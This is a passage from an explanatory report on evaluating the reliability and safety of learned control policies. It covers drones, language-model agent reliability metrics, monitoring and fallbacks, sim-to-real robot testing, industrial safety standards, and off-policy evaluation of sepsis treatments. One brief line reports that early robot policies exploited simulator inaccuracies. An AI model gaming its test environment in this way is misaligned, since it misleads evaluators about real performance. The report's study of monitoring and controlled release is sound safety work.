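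The analysis also revealed a problem that was not visible in the success rate. Even with one tree and no wind, where every episode succeeded and an ordinary benchmark score would have been 100%, the drone came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree.

The evidence does not support Senczyszyn and colleagues' conclusion that the drone is safe in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles stay the same size. With 19 successes in 20 episodes, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 22%, and the drone broke its separation limit even in calm air. The study is more convincing as a way to find problems than as evidence that the remaining conditions are safe.

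The two methods could work well together. For the drone, the buyer would learn from hazard analysis to include separation in the definition of failure and to vary wind and tree layout instead of generic noise. An acceptance test with thousands of episodes could then measure the failure rate. Neither method guarantees a complete list of hazards, and Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that theirs depends on expert judgement and may miss rare cases.

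### Reliability of language-model agents

Researchers have begun to measure a similar gap in language-model agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Dimension | Metrics |
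|---|---|
| Consistency: does the agent behave the same way on repeated attempts? | Outcomes; mix of actions; order of actions; use of time and money |
| Robustness: does it still work when conditions change? | Tool failures; changes in data formats and interfaces; rephrased instructions |
| Predictability: does its confidence match its results? | Calibration; ability to tell successes from failures; Brier score, which combines both |
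| Safety: how often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without violations; severity of violations |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task with four successes in five attempts scores 0.36, and one with five successes or five failures scores 1. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy.

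Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score but keep safety separate, because an average can hide rare disasters. Their safety score can hide them too, because it multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one with minor violations in 4%.

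They tested 15 models, counting two settings of GPT-5.2 separately:

- Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, and the Haiku versions of Claude 3.5 and Claude 3
- Google: Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Pro, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash
- OpenAI: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 (both settings), o1, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo

The agents attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably and rule violations became rarer, but agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every attempt. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

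The overall trend probably understates progress in some areas. Most models already scored near the maximum for handling tool failures and format changes, so those parts of the average had little room to rise. On the two benchmarks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.95 and 0.97 for robustness but 0.61 and 0.84 for consistency, according to the *Agent* page of the Princeton project's online dashboard.

Newer measurements also show that a more capable model is not necessarily more consistent. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (November 2026) gave models five attempts at each of its difficult programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks but all five times on only 9, while GPT-6 Astra did so at least once on 36 and all five times on 15. Claude Opus 5.5 is the better choice for a user who can make several attempts and check them, and GPT-6 Astra is better for a user who needs the first attempt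 to work.

A single recorded run can also be misleading. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that 18% to 46% of them, depending on the model, gave varying results. Tasks with a recorded pass tended to score lower when repeated, and tasks with a recorded failure tended to score higher. These effects cancelled out in the overall average, so the benchmark score stayed stable while individual results varied.

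### After a policy passes

Passing an acceptance test justifies a limited release. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organizations should require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a restricted pilot to full use, and higher minimums when no person reviews its actions.

The rule of three can help set the size of each stage. After n supervised episodes without a failure, the next m episodes should produce at most about 3m/n failures on average. After 300 clean pilot episodes, a second stage of 600 could still have about six failures, and one of 3,000 about 30. The operator should choose a size that keeps that number tolerable. A pilot episode should count as a failure if a supervisor had to step in, because later stages may have no supervisor.

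Once the policy is in use, the operator should monitor both conditions and outcomes. Monitoring conditions can prevent harm. For example, a drone tested only in light wind can turn back when the wind rises. But this works only for conditions the system can measure and someone thought to include. Monitoring outcomes can reveal other changes, if the operator records safety costs as well as success. After the layout change in the driving task, a monitor that tracked only task completion would have shown a perfect record while nine episodes in ten went over the safety budget.

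Small changes in the rate of rare failures take a long time to detect. Suppose a policy normally fails in 1% of episodes, and an alarm sounds if there are 16 or more failures in 1,000 episodes. The alarm will sound by chance in about 5% of 1,000-episode periods, and it will catch a doubling of the failure rate about 85% of the time. If each failure is serious, waiting for 16 of them is unacceptable, so the operator also needs to record near misses.

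An alarm is useful only if there is a fallback, such as a simpler controller, a safe stop or a person who can take over. The fallback needs its own tests. Suppose a policy would fail in 5% of episodes, the monitor catches 90% of those in time, and the fallback succeeds in 80% of the cases it receives. The remaining failure rate is

5% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 1.4%,

plus any failures that the fallback causes after false alarms. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore adds recoverability and governability to the properties to evaluate in systems that act on the outside world. These are, roughly, whether the system can return to a safe working state and whether people can keep control of it.

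A related safeguard, called a shield, blocks or replaces individual actions that break a rule. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that shields work well against known hazards but less well against unanticipated behaviour. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) tested a similar idea on language-model agents by adding instructions and blocking actions in situations that had led to failures. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.6% of 87 tasks on both of two attempts, up from 64.4%, while the share it solved at least once changed by only 1.2 points. Rules written in response to failures on a benchmark may help less on new tasks. Agarwal and Jain also work for a company that sells reliability tools.

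Retraining produces a new policy, so the operator has to repeat the acceptance test. Senczyszyn and colleagues' method accounts for this by returning to the second step of the hazard analysis after every round of retraining. For the drone, they added training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they have not yet reported whether these changes made it safer. Gazi and colleagues describe a similar cycle for systems that interact with people, in which researchers analyse the data from one deployment and revise the algorithm before the next. An unchanged policy also needs occasional retesting if its surroundings change.

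Each retest gives a vendor another chance to pass by luck. If a policy's true failure rate is exactly at the limit, it has up to a 10% chance of passing a test at 90% confidence. If the vendor submits seven such versions, the chance that at least one passes is up to 52%. The buyer can keep this chance to at most 10% by dividing the 10% among the submissions, for example by allowing a 5% chance of error on the first, 2.5% on the second and half the previous amount on each one after that.

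## Robotics: from simulation to hardware

Most reinforcement learning policies for robots learn in simulation, because trial and error requires more trials than are practical on a real machine. A policy that needs 300,000 one-minute episodes would occupy one robot day and night for nearly seven months. Someone would also have to reset the scene after each episode and repair the robot after each bad fall. A simulator can run thousands of robots at once, restart them instantly and break none of them, so developers also test policies in simulation. But success in simulation is a biased guide to performance on hardware, which is what an operator needs to know.

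### Where simulators go wrong

Contact is hard to simulate. Whether a gripper holds a metal bracket depends on the exact shapes of both, how much their surfaces deform, and friction, which changes with dust, moisture and wear. Simulators simplify all of these, so a grasp that holds in simulation may slip on the real robot.

Delay is another source of error. A simulator can pause while the policy computes its next action, but a real robot and its surroundings keep moving. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), a survey of learned robot control, describes a policy that takes 100 milliseconds to choose a batch of actions and then carries out one every 20 milliseconds. By the third action, the camera image used to choose it is 140 milliseconds old. In that time, an object on a conveyor belt running at one metre per second has moved 14 centimetres.

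Real sensors also fail in ways that simulated ones may not. Depth cameras often misread glass and shiny metal. Gao and colleagues cite a method that raised a two-fingered gripper's success rate from 12% to 72% by filling in missing depth readings for transparent objects. Most of those failures would not have appeared in a simulator with perfect depth readings. In one simulated benchmark, moving the camera cut a model's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%, so a slightly different camera mount could be a serious problem on a real robot.

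Developers often vary friction, mass, lighting and delay at random during training, a technique called domain randomization. This makes a policy less sensitive to errors in the simulator, but it doesn't measure them.

Simulation may overestimate how well a policy trained in the simulator will work on hardware, because the policy can exploit the simulator's inaccuracies, as the Open Ant's early policies did. It can also underestimate policies trained on real demonstrations, because the simulated images and forces are unfamiliar to them.

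Even a simulator update can change a policy's measured success rate. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) compares two versions of MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. On one task whose starting scene changed with the update, the same policy's successes rose from 11 to 37 out of 50 attempts. Its success rate barely changed on tasks whose scenes stayed the same.

In some simulators, average scores closely track those on real robots. *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real scores over 22 combinations of robot and task, so tasks that are hard in simulation tend to be hard in reality. The scores themselves could still differ, since the correlation would be just as high if every real score were half the simulated one. The correlation also doesn't show that the simulator can predict which attempts will fail.

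### Small gains on the LIBERO benchmark

Many comparisons of robot policies are run only in simulation. In LIBERO, one of the most popular benchmarks, a simulated arm must follow written instructions, such as to move a bowl. Most of the leading entries are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements and learn mainly from human demonstrations. Their scores are now very close. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six models had average success rates between 96.5% and 98.1%.

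Gao and colleagues warn that many reported improvements on LIBERO lack statistical significance. The finding comes from *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which audited five benchmarks. Among papers that claimed to beat the previous best score, only 19.8% of the gains on LIBERO were provably significant at the 5% level, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The shares were higher on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 partly because fewer papers use those benchmarks and the scores are further apart.

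Most papers publish only average success rates, which can be too little to show that one policy is better than another. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 485 of 500 episodes (97%) and a new one in 490 of the same 500 (98%). The strength of this evidence depends on which episodes each policy failed. If the new policy succeeded everywhere the old one did and in five more episodes, two equally good policies would produce such a result by chance only about 3% of the time. If the two policies failed in entirely different episodes, the new one won 15 and lost 10, which would happen by chance about 21% of the time.

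Jiang and colleagues call a gain provably significant only if every set of outcomes consistent with the published scores would pass the significance test. The other 80% of gains therefore include some that cannot be significant and some whose significance cannot be determined from the published scores. Researchers could resolve the undetermined cases by publishing the result of each episode, which would require no extra testing.

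Even a significant gain on LIBERO would be weak evidence of general skill. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model that could not read instructions and was given a number for each task instead. On three of LIBERO's four parts, it came within one percentage point of the best published score, and on the fourth it scored 92.4% against 98.8%. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings, and models that had scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to 0%.

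### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A developer with a simulator and limited time on the robot can use the real trials to correct the simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, propose a method called SureSim:

1. Draw n + N situations at random from the conditions of use, and build a simulated copy of each.
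2. Run the policy in simulation in all of them.
3. Choose n of the situations at random and run the policy there on the real robot as well.
4. Average all the simulated scores, then add the average difference between the real and simulated scores in the n pairs.

If Yᵢ is the real score in situation i and fᵢ is the simulated score, the estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ⁺ᴺ fᵢ.

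The first term measures the simulator's error, and the second comes from the large simulated sample. The estimate is right on average no matter how biased the simulator is, because the bias appears in both terms with opposite signs and cancels out.

In one experiment, a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate had to do the same with other objects. A score of 1 meant complete success, and a successful grasp earned partial credit. On 60 real objects the average score was 0.246, and on simulated copies of the same objects it was 0.188. Another 700 simulated objects brought the overall simulated average to 0.175. The estimate is therefore

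0.246 − 0.188 + 0.175 = 0.233.

It is slightly below the real average because the 60 objects were a little easier, at least in simulation, than the other 700.

With enough simulated trials, the variance of the estimate approaches Var(Y − f)/n, while the variance from real trials alone is Var(Y)/n. Simulation therefore helps only if the paired differences vary less than the real scores do. Since

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2ρσ_Yσ_f,

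where ρ is the correlation and σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations, this requires ρ > σ_f/(2σ_Y). If real and simulated scores vary equally, the correlation has to exceed 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested the tomato policy and π₀, a general-purpose VLA model, with 60 paired trials each time:

| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of paired differences | Real trials saved |
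|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π₀, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato policy, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, which would otherwise have taken about 80 real trials. More simulation helps only up to a point. For π₀ with four starting positions, the interval stopped narrowing after about 5,000 simulated trials, because the 60 pairs still limited how well the method could measure the simulator's error.

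In the last row, simulation made the estimate worse. The real robot scored 0.983 on average, so there were hardly any failures to predict, and the simulator's errors only added noise. This limits the method's use in safety testing, because a policy that is ready for release should rarely fail. If a policy fails in 1% of episodes, there is a 55% chance that 60 real trials contain no failures, in which case the pairs can't be used to test whether the simulator predicts failures.

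The guarantee also assumes that the paired and additional situations come from the same distribution. In these experiments, the additional objects came from a separate digital collection, so this assumption held only approximately. The policies had learned from demonstrations, but the method uses only their scores, so it would work the same way for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### Choosing a checkpoint for a humanoid

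A developer has to choose a policy before testing it on hardware. During training in simulation, the average reward usually rises, levels off and then fluctuates, so many late checkpoints look about equally good. Khor and Weng (2025) write in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* that engineers usually try several on the robot and keep one that works. Khor and Weng propose ranking the checkpoints by how badly each might do if conditions on the robot differed from those in the simulator.

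Let q(s) be the share of time that the simulated robot spends in state s, and ψ(s) the reward there. The real robot may visit the same states in different proportions, ρ(s). Khor and Weng look for the proportions that make the average reward as low as possible:

minimize Σ ψ(s)ρ(s) subject to Σ ρ(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k.

The number k limits how far the proportions can shift. For small k, the answer is the mean reward minus √k standard deviations, so a checkpoint with steady rewards ranks above one with the same mean but occasional low rewards. The answer is also never higher than the CVaR at α = 1/(1 + k), which at k = 2.5 is the average reward over the worst 29% of states. But a state that never occurred in the simulator gets no weight, however large k is.

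Khor and Weng tested the method on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, with checkpoints from two training runs. They scored how well each ranking matched the ranking on hardware, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. For 13 checkpoints stepping in place, training reward was negatively related to real performance, and ordinary simulated tests scored below 0.25. The worst-case ranking reached 0.55 at the best value of k.

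They also tested five checkpoints on soft, slippery ground covered with foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. Ordinary simulation already ranked all five correctly on overall performance, but on stability alone it scored −0.3, while the worst-case ranking scored 0.9.

These results are promising but weak. A random ordering of five checkpoints would score at least 0.9 about 4% of the time, and the best figures come from values of k that were singled out only after the hardware tests. Khor and Weng also offer a proof that the worst-case ranking is never less reliable than the ordinary one, but it relies on the claim that shifting weight towards bad outcomes reduces the variance. For policy A, whose disasters are rare, a small shift towards them increases the variance. A developer could use the method to choose a few checkpoints to try on the robot, as with seeds that transfer differently, but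 the checkpoint finally chosen still needs its own hardware test.

### What a 96% success rate means for an operator

In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) reported that a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models had handled car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. The robot moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the line needed them. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, the length of the test or the pace of the line.

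If attempts are independent, a 96% success rate means about 40 failures in 1,000 attempts. The chance of 100 successes in a row is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 1.7%. If p is the failure probability and each attempt takes time t, the mean time between failures is t/p. This table assumes one attempt per minute:

| Success rate | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Chance of 100 successes in a row | Mean time between failures |
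|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 0.003% | 10 minutes |
| 96% | 40 | 1.7% | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 10 | 37% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 | 90% | 17 hours |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 99% | 7 days |

At a 96% success rate, an eight-hour shift would have about 19 failures. Real failures often cluster, for example when a bin contains bent brackets, so some shifts would be much worse than others.

The undisclosed number of trials also matters, because a 96% success rate would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 17.6% after 25 trials but about 5.2% after 1,000.

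A robot model's success rate on one task is a poor guide to its success rate on another. The Chinese outlet 智东西 reports in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that the same model closed a toolbox in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging cup in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the previous model succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in.

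A failure causes less trouble if the robot can recover without help. Suppose the robot in the factory example fails after every 25 minutes of work and each failure needs a five-minute visit from a worker. The robot then works 25 minutes out of every 30, or 83% of the time. If it could correct 90% of its failures itself, it would need a worker only once every 250 minutes of work and would work 98% of the time, ignoring the time spent on retries. A tester should measure the recovery rate directly, because a robot that has misjudged a bracket's position once may well do so again. Gao and colleagues add that a 90% success rate with retries differs from 90% on the first attempt, so a report should state which it gives.

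Severity matters even more. A dropped bracket may cost a few seconds, a bracket in the machinery can stop the line, and an arm that hits a worker can cause an injury. An operator should therefore record these outcomes separately and calculate an upper bound on the rate of each. After 1,000 attempts without an injury, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of more than one injury per 480-attempt shift.

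### Evidence from real robots

Walking is one of the most mature uses of reinforcement learning in robotics. Boston Dynamics and ANYbotics both use it in the walking controllers of the four-legged robots they sell for industrial inspection. In 2022, ETH Zurich reported that its ANYmal robot had climbed 120 metres up a mountain in 31 minutes without falling, using a policy trained in simulation. The rule of three also applies to time, so after T hours without a failure, the 95% lower bound on the mean time between failures is about T/3. Thirty-one minutes without a fall therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the mean time between falls is at least about ten minutes. A buyer needs to know the rate of falls and human interventions per hour or per kilometre, broken down by terrain and software version.

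Robots that handle objects have some longer records. Gao and colleagues cite π*₀.₆, a VLA model trained partly by reinforcement learning, which made espresso for 13 hours in one run and folded laundry for more than two hours in a home it had not seen before. They caution that a long run does not by itself show how often people had to help. Even with no failures, 13 hours would support a mean time between failures of only about four hours. They also cite a fleet that Herzog and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to sort office waste. The fleet reduced the amount of waste in the wrong bin by up to 53%, but this figure does not measure how often the robots needed help.

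Reinforcement learning can also improve a policy quickly on the robot itself. In Real-Time EXPO-FT, another system in the survey, a small network learns to correct a larger model's actions while the robot moves. Across four tasks, successes rose from 50 to 116 out of 120 attempts after at most ten minutes of data collection on the robot. The 95% upper bound on the final failure rate is 7.5%. People had to reset the scene and check the results, so the trials did not test unattended operation.

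AutoEval, an automated test station for robot arms, has a published rate of three human interventions in 24 hours, or one every eight hours. The rate comes from one station, which ran about 850 attempts in a day. Three events are too few for a precise estimate, so the 95% interval for the mean time between interventions is wide, from about 3 to 39 hours. The longest record in the survey is 104 days of autonomous operation, the combined total of four mobile robot deployments in STRANDS, a project on long-term autonomy rather than reinforcement learning.

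Shared testing provides broader evidence, though mainly about policies that learned from demonstrations. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five VLA models and three general-purpose AI models on four kinds of robot. Over 41 days in September and October 2026, operators ran 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. In each comparison, two models attempted the same task on the same robot, without the operator knowing which was which.

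None of the models had been trained on these specific tasks, and none succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any category, such as stacking or opening and closing things. The success rate was 30.7% on the easier tasks, which operators had rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and only 0.4% on the hardest, rated 9 or 10. These success rates are far below the scores above 96% on LIBERO, where models are trained on demonstrations of the test tasks.

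Training on the task helped a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues also trained each VLA model on 100 demonstrations per task and tested it 25 times. The best model, π₀.₅, averaged a 93.6% success rate on a two-armed robot. Another model opened a drawer with a Franka arm in every trial but never managed to put a marker in a holder. On the G1 humanoid, no model completed any of the five tasks.

Operators stopped two of these tests for safety reasons, one after a single attempt and the other after nine. Nguyen and colleagues scored the remaining attempts as zero and marked both results with a note. Without the note, readers could not tell a robot that seemed likely to damage something from one that harmlessly missed the marker holder, since both would have a 0% success rate.

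### What safety standards require

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international standard for industrial robots. It requires manufacturers and the companies that install robots to identify hazards, reduce the risks, and check that the protective measures work. These measures include guards, emergency stops, and limits on speed and force. Robot safety standards do not set a minimum success rate for a task.

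Where people and robots share a space, the system usually slows or stops the robot as a person approaches, or limits how hard it can press or strike. The specification ISO/TS 15066 lists force limits for different parts of the body, such as 140 newtons for a hand trapped against a surface. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots.

The standards also require the safety functions to be reliable. A common requirement is performance level d of ISO 13849-1, which allows between one dangerous failure per 10 million hours and one per million hours. Showing by testing alone that a safety function meets the less strict of these rates would take about 3 million hours without a failure, or more than three years with 100 robots running day and night. As with driving mileage, this is rarely practical, so engineers calculate the rate from the known reliability of components, backup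 channels and automatic fault checks. No comparable calculation exists for a neural network that chooses a robot's movements.

A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the safety function separate from the policy. For example, a laser scanner can cut the robot's power whenever someone comes too close, whatever the policy's output. The policy can then fail in 4% of attempts without making the scanner less reliable. If the safety function itself relies on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour, the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess it.

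However, cutting the power is not always safe. A fixed arm stops, but a humanoid without power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. ISO has therefore begun work on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Until such rules are in force, the company installing a humanoid has to account for falls in its own risk assessment, for example by keeping people beyond the robot's reach if it falls.

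## Healthcare: judging a treatment policy from past records

A hospital can't test a new dosing policy by trying it on critically ill patients, the way a developer who distrusts a simulator can try a policy on the real robot. It usually starts with off-policy evaluation, which uses records of what clinicians did.

Much of the research concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the best doses. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses the records of 19,275 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, a public database. It divides each stay into four-hour steps. At each step, a policy chooses one of five levels of fluids and one of five levels of vasopressors, which makes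 25 options. The only reward comes at the end and is 100 if the patient survives and −100 if not.

### How importance sampling works

Let π_b(a | s) be the probability that clinicians give treatment a to a patient in state s, and π_e(a | s) the probability that the new policy does. A record H is a sequence of states and treatments. Under a policy π, its probability is

P_π(H) = p(s₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

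where p(s₀) is the probability of the patient's first state and P describes how patients respond to treatment. Nobody knows P, but it is the same whoever makes the decisions, so it cancels from the ratio of the two probabilities:

w(H) = ∏ₜ π_e(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ).

This ratio is an importance weight, like the ones that correct for a tester's choice of difficult conditions. With n records and returns Rᵢ, the estimated value of the new policy is

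V̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢRᵢ.

Suppose the new policy always picks the same treatment in a given state, clinicians choose that treatment half the time, and each patient needs ten decisions. A single mismatch gives a record a weight of zero. All ten decisions match with probability 0.5¹⁰, or one in 1,024, so about 10 out of 10,000 records remain usable, each with a weight of 1,024.

The table shows the expected number of usable records out of 10,000.

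| Agreement on each decision | 10 decisions | 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 1,074 | 115 |
| 90% | 3,487 | 1,216 |
| 95% | 5,987 | 3,585 |

Ten usable records are too few to show that the policy lowers mortality. Even if all ten patients survived, the 95% upper bound on the policy's mortality would be 26%, higher than the roughly 21% mortality under ordinary care in Gottesman and colleagues' data.

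The usable records may also have very unequal weights. If returns have variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ²Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)², treating the weights as fixed. An ordinary average of m returns has variance σ²/m, so the weighted records are worth as much as

m = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

ordinary ones. This number is the effective sample size. Ten records with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one has a weight of 91 and the other nine have a weight of 1, it is only 1.2, because a single patient decides almost the whole result.

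### Estimates that vary less

Ordinary importance sampling can give impossible answers. In the example, chance might produce 15 matching records instead of 10. If all 15 patients survived, the estimate would be 1,024 × 15 × 100 / 10,000 = 154, although no policy can score above 100. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

V̂ = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

This gives 100. The estimate stays within the range of the observed returns and usually varies much less, but it is biased in small samples. With only one matching record, the estimate equals that patient's return.

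In a model-based estimate, the evaluator uses every record to fit a model of how patients respond to each treatment, then simulates the new policy in it. The result is steadier, but the model's predictions are guesses wherever clinicians rarely gave a treatment. Using such a model, Gottesman and colleagues estimated the value of their learned policy at about 70. They discounted returns by 5% per step, so with an average stay of 13 steps, a policy would score only about 50 even if every patient survived. A score of 70 would require every patient to survive and the average stay to fall by roughly half.

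A doubly robust estimate combines the two approaches. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the formula, which works backwards from the last decision:

V_DR(sₜ) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ(rₜ + γV_DR(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)).

V̂ and Q̂ are the model's predictions before and after the recorded treatment, rₜ is the reward, γ is the discount factor and ρₜ is the importance weight of one decision. SureSim similarly corrects a robot simulator by adding the average error measured in real trials. The doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the model or the clinicians' treatment probabilities are right. Its correction comes from matching records, so where there are none, the estimate is just the model's prediction.

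The probabilities are a weak point because doctors do not write down how likely they were to choose another dose. Researchers have to estimate π_b from what doctors did with similar patients, and the errors at each step multiply across the whole record.

### Reasons missing from the records

All four estimators assume that the records contain every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill in a way that doctors can see but nobody records. Treatment lowers mortality from 50% to 40% among the severely ill and from 10% to 5% among the others. Doctors treat 90% of the severely ill and 10% of the others.

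| Policy | Mortality estimated from records | True mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 36.5% | 22.5% |
| Treat no one | 14% | 30% |

The estimates favour treating no one because most untreated patients in the records were not very ill. More records would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can show that the records include every factor that affects both treatment and outcome, so the evaluator has to ask clinicians what they consider when deciding on treatment.

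The bias can also run in the opposite direction. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) reports a policy that consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while clinicians gave them only about 40% of the time, and much less in the last ten hours. Families often decide to stop intensive treatment at that stage, but the data did not include those decisions. An algorithm trained on such data may therefore treat stopping as a mistake because the patient died afterwards.

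The problem largely disappears if a computer made the original decisions. For example, an app that chooses messages at random can store the exact probability of each choice. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) proves that importance sampling with these stored probabilities stays correct even if the app used information that the evaluator can't see. If the app gives every option a chance of at least 20%, no single decision can have a weight above 5.

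The records must also include cases where clinicians gave each treatment the new policy would choose. Tang and Wiens (2023) show in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* that ordinary importance sampling leaves out the returns from untried treatments, which amounts to counting them as zero. If survival scores 100 and death −100, this scores an untried treatment as if half the patients died, whatever its real effect.

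### Why the worst outcomes are harder to estimate

A new policy can do better or worse than clinicians only where its decisions differ from theirs, and those cases have the fewest matching records. Suppose 5% of 10,000 patients are severely ill, and each patient's record contains ten decisions. The policy agrees with clinicians on 90% of decisions for ordinary patients but only 50% for the severely ill. About 3,300 records of ordinary patients match the policy on all ten decisions. The expected number of matching records from severely ill patients is 0.5, and there is a 61% chance that none match.

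If no severely ill patient's record matches the policy, the effective sample size is about 3,300, which looks excellent, but the weighted estimate contains no information about the severely ill. If one does match, its weight of 1,024 cuts the effective sample size to about 100. A high effective sample size can therefore mean that the most important patients are missing from the estimate, so evaluators should report effective sample size separately for each level of severity.

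Chandak and colleagues extend importance sampling from the mean to the whole distribution of returns. They estimate the probability of a return of x or less as

F̂(x) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ · 1{Rᵢ ≤ x},

where 1{Rᵢ ≤ x} is 1 if the return is at most x and 0 otherwise. To find the CVaR, the evaluator sorts the records from the lowest return upwards, adds up wᵢ/n until the total reaches α, and averages the returns in that tail. In the example with ten usable records, each one makes up about 10% of the estimated distribution. At α = 0.05, the CVaR is just the return of the worst matching patient. With ten usable records in the tail instead of half a record, the evaluator would have a reasonable estimate, but this would take about 200,000 records in all.

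If the return records only survival, every policy under which at least 5% of patients die has the same CVaR at α = 0.05, which is the value assigned to a death. Tail measures are more informative for outcomes that vary in severity, such as blood sugar. Chandak and colleagues tested their method on a diabetes simulator, among other problems.

They also calculate a high-confidence lower bound on the CVaR:

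1. Choose several levels of return.
2. At each level, calculate a confidence interval for the share of patients with returns at or below it. This is an interval for an ordinary average, because the share is the average of wᵢ · 1{Rᵢ ≤ x}.
3. Divide the allowed 5% chance of error among the levels, so that all the intervals are likely to be right together. They form a band around the true distribution.
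4. Find the worst distribution that fits inside the band and calculate its CVaR.

Large weights make such bounds very loose. With 10,000 records and weights of up to 1,024, Hoeffding's inequality would subtract 12.5 from an estimated survival probability, which can't exceed 1. Chandak and colleagues use a tighter interval that limits the influence of extreme weights. Even so, their bounds on CVaR needed more data than those on the median, and the variance grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Bootstrap intervals were much narrower but have no guarantee.

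*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reduces the variance with a doubly robust estimate of the distribution of returns. Off-policy risk assessment estimates this distribution once and calculates any number of risk measures from it, with error bounds that hold for all of them together. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) introduced the method for single decisions. If returns range from 0 to D, an error of ε in the estimated distribution can cause an error of Dε/α in the CVaR. For example, with returns from 0 to 100 and α = 0.05, an error of two percentage points can change the CVaR by 40.

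Huang and colleagues also prove that for any method, given enough records, there is some case in which the expected error is at least proportional to √(E[w²]/n), which is roughly one divided by the square root of the effective sample size. A method can beat this limit in a particular case only if its assumptions suit that case. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) reports that its neural network can learn the full distribution from as many records as conventional methods need for the mean, but no network can learn the effect of a treatment that does not appear in the records.

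### What happened on sepsis records

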